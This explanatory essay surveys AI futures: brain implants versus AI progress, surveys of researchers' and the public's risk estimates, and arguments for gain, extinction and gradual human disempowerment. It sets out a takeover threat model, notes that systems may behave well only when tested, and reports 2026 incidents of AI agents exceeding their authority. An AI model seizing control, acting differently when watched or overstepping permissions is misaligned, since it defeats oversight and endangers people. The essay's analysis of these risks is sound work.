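Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, think brain-computer interfaces will not let people keep pace with AI. They explain why in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their book about extinction from AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask readers to imagine trying to make horses competitive with the Model T, Ford's car of 1908, by attaching machinery to them. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would learn to build racing cars long before they could build the horse, even if they started on the horse twenty years before the first mass-market car.

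Yudkowsky had made the same point earlier with his analogy about enlarging a bird to the size of a 747. It is a strong reason to doubt that augmented people could outpace AI. But people didn't have to outrun cars to benefit from them, because they could drive them. Drivers always decided where a Model T went, and whether people can benefit from AI in a similar way depends on whether they can keep deciding its goals.

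Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss getting information into the brain. Screens already do this, and the visual system is very good at absorbing words, so an implant that merely delivered a textbook's contents to some part of the brain would not improve on reading. To teach someone faster, the implant would have to change their beliefs and skills in the right way, which would require knowing how the brain represents them. Neuroscientists are far from knowing this, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry that partial discoveries would help AI researchers first.

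Even a perfect interface might not be enough. They say that if a person could download experiences and control ten computers at once, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. They still want people to pursue augmentation, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, but they want AI research halted as well.

### Comparing the rates of improvement

METR, which ran the trials with software developers, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It found that the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with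 about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of just over four months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time.

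Neuralink's cursor record rose from 9.51 to 11.32 bits per second in about 28 months, a gain of 19 per cent. At that pace it would double in about nine years. By comparison, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 128-fold over the same period of 28 months.

Speech implants have improved faster. Moses and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria*, reported 15 words per minute from a 50-word vocabulary. Two years later, Metzger and colleagues reached 78 words per minute in *A High-Performance Neuroprosthesis for Speech Decoding and Avatar Control*. Typing has progressed more slowly, from 90 characters per minute with a handwriting implant several years ago to 110 in the BrainGate trial, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The fast progress with speech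 is encouraging for patients, but much of it restores a normal ability, and it may slow as users approach normal speed.

METR's time horizon can't be compared with bits per second, because it concerns whole tasks that an AI system finishes by itself, while bits per second measure how quickly a person can make selections. Doubling someone's cursor speed does not let them complete tasks twice as long. A doubled time horizon also does not mean doubled intelligence, and success on tidy software tasks may not carry over to messier work. Nobody has run a fair test, which would give implant users and keyboard users the same long projects and the same AI, and would also include the AI working alone.

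A defender could also say that a merged person would not need a better implant every four months, because the AI part would improve as fast as any other AI while the connection stayed the same. But the human part would then contribute a shrinking share of the thinking, which is also the problem with Kurzweil's forecast.

### Adding brain tissue

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, describes this limit in terms of consent. Kitamura assumes that people consent to something only if their own brain does the processing behind the decision. The brain has to process any information it exchanges with a machine, so the exchange cannot exceed the brain's processing capacity. This capacity therefore sets a fixed limit on how much genuine consent a person can give, however powerful the machine becomes.

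If someone can properly consider 20 decisions an hour and the attached AI makes 20,000, the person considers one in a thousand. They could instead approve general rules and let the AI apply them, as shareholders do with a company's managers, but they would have to trust it with cases the rules don't cover.

Kitamura proposes enlarging the brain with organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In the model, people need no augmentation until AI matches them, can then manage for a time with interfaces, and eventually need organoids. Because larger organoids pose a greater risk to the person's identity, Kitamura prefers to have a machine supply part of the extra capacity so that the organoid can be smaller.

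The combination reduces the risk at any given level of capacity, but does not keep it low. Kitamura assumes that AI improves exponentially, so the tissue that handles consent would have to keep growing to match it, and the risk would grow too. Kitamura also assumes that organoids can grow without limit, and that the new tissue's decisions count as the user's own. The second assumption is very close to what people worried about identity would dispute. Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how quickly each technology advances, which matters most in a race. Researchers are only beginning to connect organoids to machines, and tissue made of neurons would be no faster than the brain.

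### Who would own the connection

A July 2026 review in the journal *Science China Information Sciences* addresses the same mismatch of speeds. According to Rambler's *Эволюция человека не успевает за развитием ИИ, считают ученые*, the review argues that the human brain reached roughly its present size 300,000 years ago, while developers can redesign an AI model and deploy it worldwide within weeks. The comparison is accurate, but evolution is a low bar for technology to beat, and nobody proposes relying on natural selection to keep up. Devices and institutions also change much faster than brains, though it is harder to tell whether they change fast enough to keep pace with AI.

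The review's more useful warning is that if interfaces succeed but only wealthy people can afford advanced cognitive support, inequality will extend from income to mental and physical ability. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, goes further and predicts that rich technologists will never let most people join them. That is a claim about motives, and companies often make more money by selling to everyone, as they did with phones. However, surgery is harder to make cheap than electronics, and Torres is right to ask who would own the computers that part of a person's mind depended on.

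People might also be pressured to merge. Erler and Müller mention armies, whose members have to obey orders, and employers who might monitor workers' brain activity with headsets. Some Chinese schools have tried headbands meant to measure pupils' attention, although critics doubt that they work reliably. Hyperdimensional favors letting individuals decide for themselves how far to merge, but leaves open whether people will be able to refuse. If augmented workers were much more productive, people who refused could lose their jobs even where the law protected their choice.

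The company that runs an interface also records its users' brain activity. Neuralink's 50,000 hours of data made its implants easier for participants to use. The recordings are also valuable to the company, and future ones might reveal moods or intentions that users would rather keep private. Hyperdimensional asks when police or courts should be able to demand such recordings. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024.

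The Chinese review proposes rules that take effect when technology reaches specified capabilities rather than on set dates. Once AI forms a working loop with the body, users should be able to disconnect at any time. That would protect a healthy person with a headset better than someone who can speak only through an implant, who also needs a guarantee that the device will keep working. Strickland and Harris (2022), in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, reported that Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants, which more than 350 people had received. One woman's implant failed while she was changing trains in the New York subway, and she never regained the sight it had given her.

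## What researchers and the public expect, 2016 to 2026

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times about how advanced AI will turn out for humanity. It contacts people who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

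| Answers collected | Researchers | Response rate | Even chance that machines outdo people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | by 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | by 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | by 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | by 2042 |

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest survey and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

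### Dividing 100 per cent among five outcomes

In the surveys, researchers are asked to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 were 20 per cent for extremely good, 25 for good on balance, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad on balance and 5 for extremely bad.

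The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was still 5 per cent in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and again in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68 per cent of those surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent.

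An invented group of five researchers shows how these results fit together.

| Researcher | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 75 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| D | 55 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| E | 15 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| **Median** | 60 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| **Mean** | 58 | 13 | 13.6 | 15.4 |

Everyone except E thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but two of these four optimists also give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. These beliefs are consistent, just as someone can expect to survive an operation and still worry about a 5 per cent chance of dying.

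The mean for extremely bad outcomes is three times the median because E alone contributes 12 of its 15.4 points. If E had said 99 instead of 60, the mean would have risen to 23.2 and the median would have stayed at 5. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean is the natural way to combine the estimates if you trust all five people equally. The means add up to 100, but the medians add up to only 95, since the middle answer in each column can come from a different person. (The 2016 medians add up to only 80 for the same reason.)

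### Has worry doubled?

Respondents to the recent surveys also estimated the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean estimate rose from 16.2 per cent in 2023 to 18.3 per cent in 2024, and the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent.

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points, so researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, though not twice as worried. In the invented group, if C moved five points from good to extremely bad, the median would likewise jump from 5 to 10 while the mean rose by one point. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 for years and then jump to 10 when a few people in the middle change their minds. Portfolio reports that across three versions of the question in 2024, 51 per cent of researchers answered 10 per cent or more, just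 enough to put the median at 10.

The question also covers severe disempowerment, as well as death. Someone who expects people to end up rich, healthy and powerless has to decide whether that counts. Two researchers who imagine the same future could therefore give very different answers.

Most of the researchers worry about harms other than extinction. When the 2024 survey asked about the next 30 years, 83 per cent said the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70 per cent were as concerned about authoritarian control and about rising inequality, but only 46 per cent were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The researchers were divided over what worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34 per cent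 choosing a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

### The public expects less from AI and fears it more

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same questions to experts and ordinary adults in 2024 and published the results in 2025. It found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of adults. The gap was similar on how people do their jobs, where 73 per cent of experts and 23 per cent of adults expected AI to be beneficial. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* reports these figures as views on jobs, but Pew asked separately about the number of jobs, which 39 per cent of experts and 64 per cent of adults expected to fall.

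Pew's experts lived in the United States and had written for or spoken at an AI conference. PC Gamer joked that they would naturally speak well of their own product. That bias may explain some of their optimism, but it can't explain all of it, because researchers recruited in much the same way told AI Impacts that their field has a real chance of leading to catastrophe.

Expecting faster progress does not seem to explain the public's fear of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the panel's forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when each group expected AI to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on software tasks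 that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Convincing people that AI is improving quickly might therefore do little to make them like it. They may doubt that they would share in the gains.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September 2026 that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs, and wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

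In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see about a 25 per cent chance that two more of the world's largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When the forecast doesn't assume rapid progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries among those economies to stay about the same.

Elon University, in North Carolina, asks invited experts to explain their expectations in essays. For its 2025 report *Being Human in 2035*, half of about 300 respondents expected AI to change people about equally for better and worse, while 23 per cent expected mostly harm and 16 per cent mostly benefit. Many feared that AI would weaken deep thinking and empathy, and hoped it would increase curiosity and creativity. The university chose whom to invite and the experts chose whether to reply, so the respondents are not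 a random sample, and their reasons are more useful than the percentages.

### How much the wording matters

Respondents to the 2024 survey gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about automating every *occupation*, their answer was 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. The definitions differ slightly, but hardly by enough to explain the 56-year gap.

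Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the surveys are biased towards alarm. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asks about extinction or something similar in four different ways, and that in 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the fourth. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result, but all four versions ask for a percentage, which may matter more than the phrasing. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5 per cent among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds, a 750,000-fold difference. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the format might affect their answers less, but someone who thinks a risk is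 small and has to name a percentage will easily say 1 or 5.

Readers can also mistake what a survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted what share of the panel's members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average prediction was 23 per cent. The institute at first reported this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress. The two differ because someone could be sure that 23 per cent of the panel would say so and also sure that those members would be wrong. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

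In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an outcome could count as catastrophic if it cost more than 100 billion dollars, as a single severe hurricane can. The paper's 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. They judged that five would stay above that level even with practical countermeasures, including inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

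### Who answers

Only a tenth of the researchers invited to take the 2024 survey replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, which would have inflated the result. The three extinction questions drew 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2 per cent. If everyone else invited would have answered zero, the mean for the whole group would still be about 1.4 per cent. If the others would have answered 5 per cent on average, it would be about 6 per cent. The true figure could also be higher than 18 per cent, since AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked its 2023 survey for such effects and found that most groups it could compare had responded at similar rates, but it could not compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

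Other ways of finding respondents produce very different numbers.

| Who answered | Chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 59 people at a 2026 meeting on existential risk | Median 25%, mean 34% (before 2100) |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | Mean 50.5% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the Harvard figure partly to self-selection, since people who go to a talk about AI risk tend to be worried already. The event's version of the question also included the condition that AI development would be unimpeded.

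The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of such companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, so the interviews don't make up for the shortage in the AI Impacts sample.

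Training neural networks also teaches these researchers little about labour markets, elections or war. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* defends the survey but concedes that very few respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term effects.

### The record of past forecasts

In 2016, surveyed researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything in 45 years. Eight years later, the estimate was 18 years. Each survey questioned a somewhat different group, but every revision brought the date closer, which suggests that the earlier groups underestimated how fast AI would advance.

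Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025. The institute later found no clear relationship between how accurate participants' short-term predictions were and how much they worried about extinction. So the record is a reason to expect faster progress than forecasters predict, but it doesn't show whose view of the danger to trust.

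Forecasts about the final outcome are much harder to check. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on 100 different days, it should rain on about ten of them. But superhuman AI will arrive at most once, and if people survive, that will be compatible with a risk of either 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Forecasters also have no earlier cases to learn from, and those who use comparisons have to choose between very different ones, such as the steam engine and the arrival of a more powerful people.

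Without such checks, thoughtful people still disagree widely. Even after the most extreme tenth of estimates were left out, the tournament's specialists and superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at anywhere from less than one in a million to 37 per cent. The institute later had sceptical and worried forecasters debate the risk. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points at the start and by nearly as much at the end. They disagreed partly about timing, since their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that period, and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

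### What "more likely" can mean

Most AI researchers who reply to surveys think advanced AI is more likely to be good for humanity than bad. Their opinions are weak evidence that it will be, but they do count against claims that everyone who understands the technology expects disaster, or that no one does.

Even if they are right, AI could still be a bad gamble. Suppose two people agree that a good outcome has a 60 per cent chance and is worth 1, that extinction has a 5 per cent chance, and that nothing else matters. The first considers extinction five times as bad as the good outcome is good, so she gets an expected value of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 and should welcome the technology. The second considers it 20 times as bad, so he gets 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40 and should not.

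The researchers' optimism is also weak evidence that people will keep their influence, since a respondent could confidently expect humanity to benefit and still be left behind.

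## The arguments for gain and for displacement, 2024 to 2026

Surveys record how likely people think each outcome is, but seldom their reasons. Several writers explain theirs in detail in essays and books from 2024 to 2026. They mostly agree that AI will become extremely capable, but disagree about how it will then help or harm people.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for gain in October 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that if developers built AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", it would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine, at the pace people would otherwise manage, in its first five to ten years. *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty's response to the essay, lists some of the advances Amodei has in mind, including preventing or treating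 nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

Amodei starts from the economic idea that adding more of one input helps little when another is in short supply. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from cleverer biologists. So he asks how much extra intelligence would speed up each kind of work. He thinks it would help biology a great deal, because more than half of all progress there comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new ways to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for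 editing genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Amodei doubts that AI could make biological discoveries a hundred times as often as now. Experiments take months on animals and years on people. Data are often poor, living things are too complicated to predict reliably, and regulators add delays. Suppose a drug needs four years of research and six years of trials. If AI does the research ten times faster but the trials take as long as before, the drug arrives after 6.4 years instead of ten, which is less than twice as fast. AI could still produce more drugs by developing hundreds at once, as Amodei envisions, but their trials would compete for volunteers.

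Part of Amodei's answer is that better drugs need smaller trials. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. As a rule, a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. This answer is good for dramatic cures but weaker for ageing, because it takes decades to show that a treatment slows ageing. Amodei admits that researchers might double the human lifespan within his ten years and not yet know it.

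A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei gives the bottlenecks too much weight, because AI could devote more intellectual labour to getting around them than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic. That is a fair reason to be less sure of the ten-year figure, though the commenter does not identify a way around any particular bottleneck.

Amodei is less confident about AI's effects on economics and politics than on medicine. He hopes that AI will help poor countries catch up, but notes that income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and that corruption and distrust may keep good plans from working. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, because it would help both sides of a conflict and make propaganda and surveillance easier. He therefore wants a coalition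 of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that support it. That strategy depends on speed, which is hard to reconcile with his 2026 call for slower progress.

"Machines of Loving Grace" makes a much stronger case that people could be healthy than that they would keep their influence. Amodei expects AI to eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economy no longer makes sense, and he says nobody has yet envisioned well what would replace that economy.

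### Altman's gentle version and the results so far

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, claimed that the takeoff had already started and was proving less weird than expected. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter article, describes the loops that drive his forecast, in which AI improves research, research yields better AI and robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for still more AI. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his view that the singularity "happens bit by bit". Altman expects some kinds of jobs to disappear, but also expects the world to become rich enough to consider policies it could not afford before.

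Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) criticizes Altman's essay for treating AI as all upside. This is slightly unfair, since Altman discusses jobs and the need to make AI safe first. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a better objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, arguing that Altman is reassuring people about an outcome that will clearly not be fine by default. Altman's main evidence is that people have coped so far, but change can accelerate smoothly and still become too fast for them. If an economy doubled every year, a parliament that took three years to pass a law would be applying it to an economy eight times as large as the one it had studied.

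Altman also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. The best support comes from mathematics, where research doesn't have to wait for biological experiments. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

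Anthropic said in September 2026 that its AI system Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But the New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the discovery is better evidence that AI can help biologists than that it can make discoveries without them.

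Medicine has moved more slowly, which is consistent with the bottlenecks Amodei describes. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. This took about 18 months, but getting results from a mid-stage trial took about four more years. In *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that over 12 weeks, patients' lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, too few to establish that the drug works.

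### Purpose when machines do everything better

If the cures Amodei describes arrive and machines do all the work, people may wonder what to do with their long and healthy lives. Amodei is fairly relaxed about this. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this does not seem to bother them much. He enjoys trying to cycle up a mountain faster even though someone else is much better at it.

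Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, thinks the problem goes further than jobs. He imagines a "solved world", in which technology is as advanced as it can be and people govern themselves well. Many leisure activities would lose much of their point there too. A pill could keep people healthy without exercise, a machine could choose furniture to suit their taste better than they could, and a robot might be better than a parent at comforting a baby. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, while in shallow redundancy people lose only their paid work.

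He replies that people could still enjoy themselves, have beautiful or interesting experiences, and set themselves artificial goals. The rules of golf, for example, forbid carrying the ball to the hole, and a machine's help would defeat the purpose in the same way. Other people can also give us purposes. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a machine cannot do it for you, even if it sings better.

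These replies work well for activities people value for their own sake, but not for those they value for the results. Someone who became a doctor to cure the sick could keep practising as a game only by giving patients worse treatment than AI could. Bostrom also considers technology that would remove boredom by changing the brain. A hedonist can welcome that, but anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine has a similar reason to refuse this.

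The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, rejects the comparison between humans and machines behind much of this debate. She argues that calling a machine superhuman because it does tasks faster or more accurately treats a human being as a bundle of tasks and leaves out much of what matters about people, such as feeling, caring for one another and taking responsibility. She worries that people who accept this standard will think less of themselves and hand over decisions they ought to make.

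Vallor has a good answer to the fear that human lives will lose their significance. A nurse who sits with a dying patient does not become less important because a machine can update the records faster. But Vallor's argument does little to protect the nurse's job or vote. A hospital can replace the nurse because a machine does the tasks the hospital measures more cheaply, even if no one believes the machine is a superior being.

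### The argument that everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Soares think an advanced AI would not leave people around to look for purpose. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers do not design an AI's behaviour piece by piece. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands the numbers well enough to know what it will do in new conditions.
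2. Training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks makes it pursue outcomes persistently and find ways around obstacles, as if it wanted things.
3. What it pursues will differ from what its developers intended. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy.
4. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and without people who might interfere.
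5. A superintelligence that tried to take control would succeed, and people would get no second chance to correct their mistake.
6. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the third step in a review in September 2025. He argued that evolution could not foresee what people would become or inspect their brains, whereas developers can test a system in thousands of situations and retrain it when they dislike the results. He also objected that slightly wrong goals need not be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. This serious problem makes success uncertain, but it does not show that developers will almost certainly fail.

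In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier doubts the fifth step. She argues that people would have only one chance if AI became overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly, and that the book does little to defend the assumption that it would. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there must still be a first system that could defeat humanity, and that lessons from weaker systems may not apply to it. The main dispute is over how far those lessons apply. Bostrom expects safety research to move much faster once researchers can study the actual system and use its abilities in their work.

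The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a hostile superintelligence might not kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so little of its resources that a slight concern for them might be enough. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a machine that captured all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that one part in two billion of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune is about 77 dollars, and that Arnault would need some reason to send you that money beyond the fact that he would hardly notice. Christiano thinks a system trained on human behaviour might well have a reason to spare people, while Yudkowsky thinks it would more likely care about something else.

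Someone who gives each of the first five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would be 3 per cent. Yudkowsky has warned that people who estimate risks this way often forget that the later steps become likelier if the early ones turn out true. The warning is sensible, but each step would need a probability of about 98 per cent for the conclusion to reach 90 per cent. The book's arguments do not support that much confidence, though they do support treating extinction as a real possibility, and even a 3 per cent chance would be an enormous risk to take.

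Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents exceeded their authority in several incidents in 2026, including a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that this breach helped revive talk of a singularity. The incidents make it harder to believe that AI systems will do only what people permit, or that test environments reliably contain them. They do not prove that the agents wanted power for its own sake, that a more capable system would want people dead, or that better training and security would fail to prevent similar incidents.

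### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system obeyed its owner. In their account, economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also cannot function without people, so an institution that treats them badly enough will eventually fail. AI threatens both protections by doing the work for which institutions need people.

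In the American economy, wages account for about 60 per cent of output and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers. If output grew a hundredfold because AI-run companies traded mostly with one another, while household spending grew fivefold, households would be richer, but their spending would fall from 70 per cent of output to 3.5 per cent. Most companies would then largely ignore what people want.

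Owners who dislike this would find it hard to hold back, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that does not. The software company that let more and more changes skip human review faced a mild form of this pressure. People may also give up before they have to. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them will train as translators, which gives companies another reason to use AI.

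Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A song spreads because people like it enough to share it, and a cult that kills all its members has nobody left to spread its beliefs. If AI systems write songs, recommend them and provide much of people's company, ideas that are bad for people could still spread because they suit the systems or their owners.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. A government with obedient machines for soldiers would not face such refusals. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in the others, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They therefore do not think it is enough to make each AI system do what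 its developers intend, because even a perfectly obedient AI could help its owner replace workers or help a president ignore voters.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts like this one for their shared assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs more defence than it usually gets, because chip factories and power stations depend on a stable society, and mass unemployment could bring strikes, sabotage or a government elected to stop AI. But such a crisis would help people keep their influence only if it came while they still had enough influence to act.

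### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy with oil states, whose governments depend less on their citizens' work. Despite their resources, these states often do less for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern called the resource curse. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax, while one funded by oil can neglect schools and still get its money. In an earlier essay, Drago argued that advanced AI, like oil, will need very wealthy backers and stay in the hands of a few.

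A resource can provide much of a government's revenue while making up a small share of the economy. In the forum discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite research on how governments' revenue sources shape their institutions. By 1900, nitrate and iodine provided about half of the Chilean government's revenue but 14 per cent of the country's output. A government could similarly come to depend on a few AI companies for revenue while most people still had jobs.

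The historical evidence on whether oil and other natural resources weaken democracy is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely on resources. Oil may be less to blame if weak governments are more likely to end up relying on it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Drago and Laine treat a richer and more unequal version of Norway as the best case.

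The comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because even those states need people as guards, clerks and engineers. It may also overstate the danger, because rival developers can reproduce one another's AI, whereas a country cannot copy another's oil field. Competition between developers could spread the gains more widely, though it would not restore the value of human labour.

Drago and Laine also expect AI to make existing wealth more powerful. Today a rich investor has trouble turning money into results, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often more devoted to their own projects than to money. With AI, the investor could buy as much talent as they wanted. Someone without capital could no longer become powerful through exceptional work, so the ranking of families and countries might become fixed. Drago and Laine doubt that politics would undo this, because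 large reductions in inequality have mostly followed wars, revolutions, state collapses and plagues.

### Votes, shares and personal assistants

One reply is that votes do not depend on work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments hesitate to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. This is good evidence that people can keep political power for decades after they stop working. But pensioners live among working people who run the courts, count the votes and serve in the army. If AI did all of those jobs, a government that lost an election might find it easier to stay in office.

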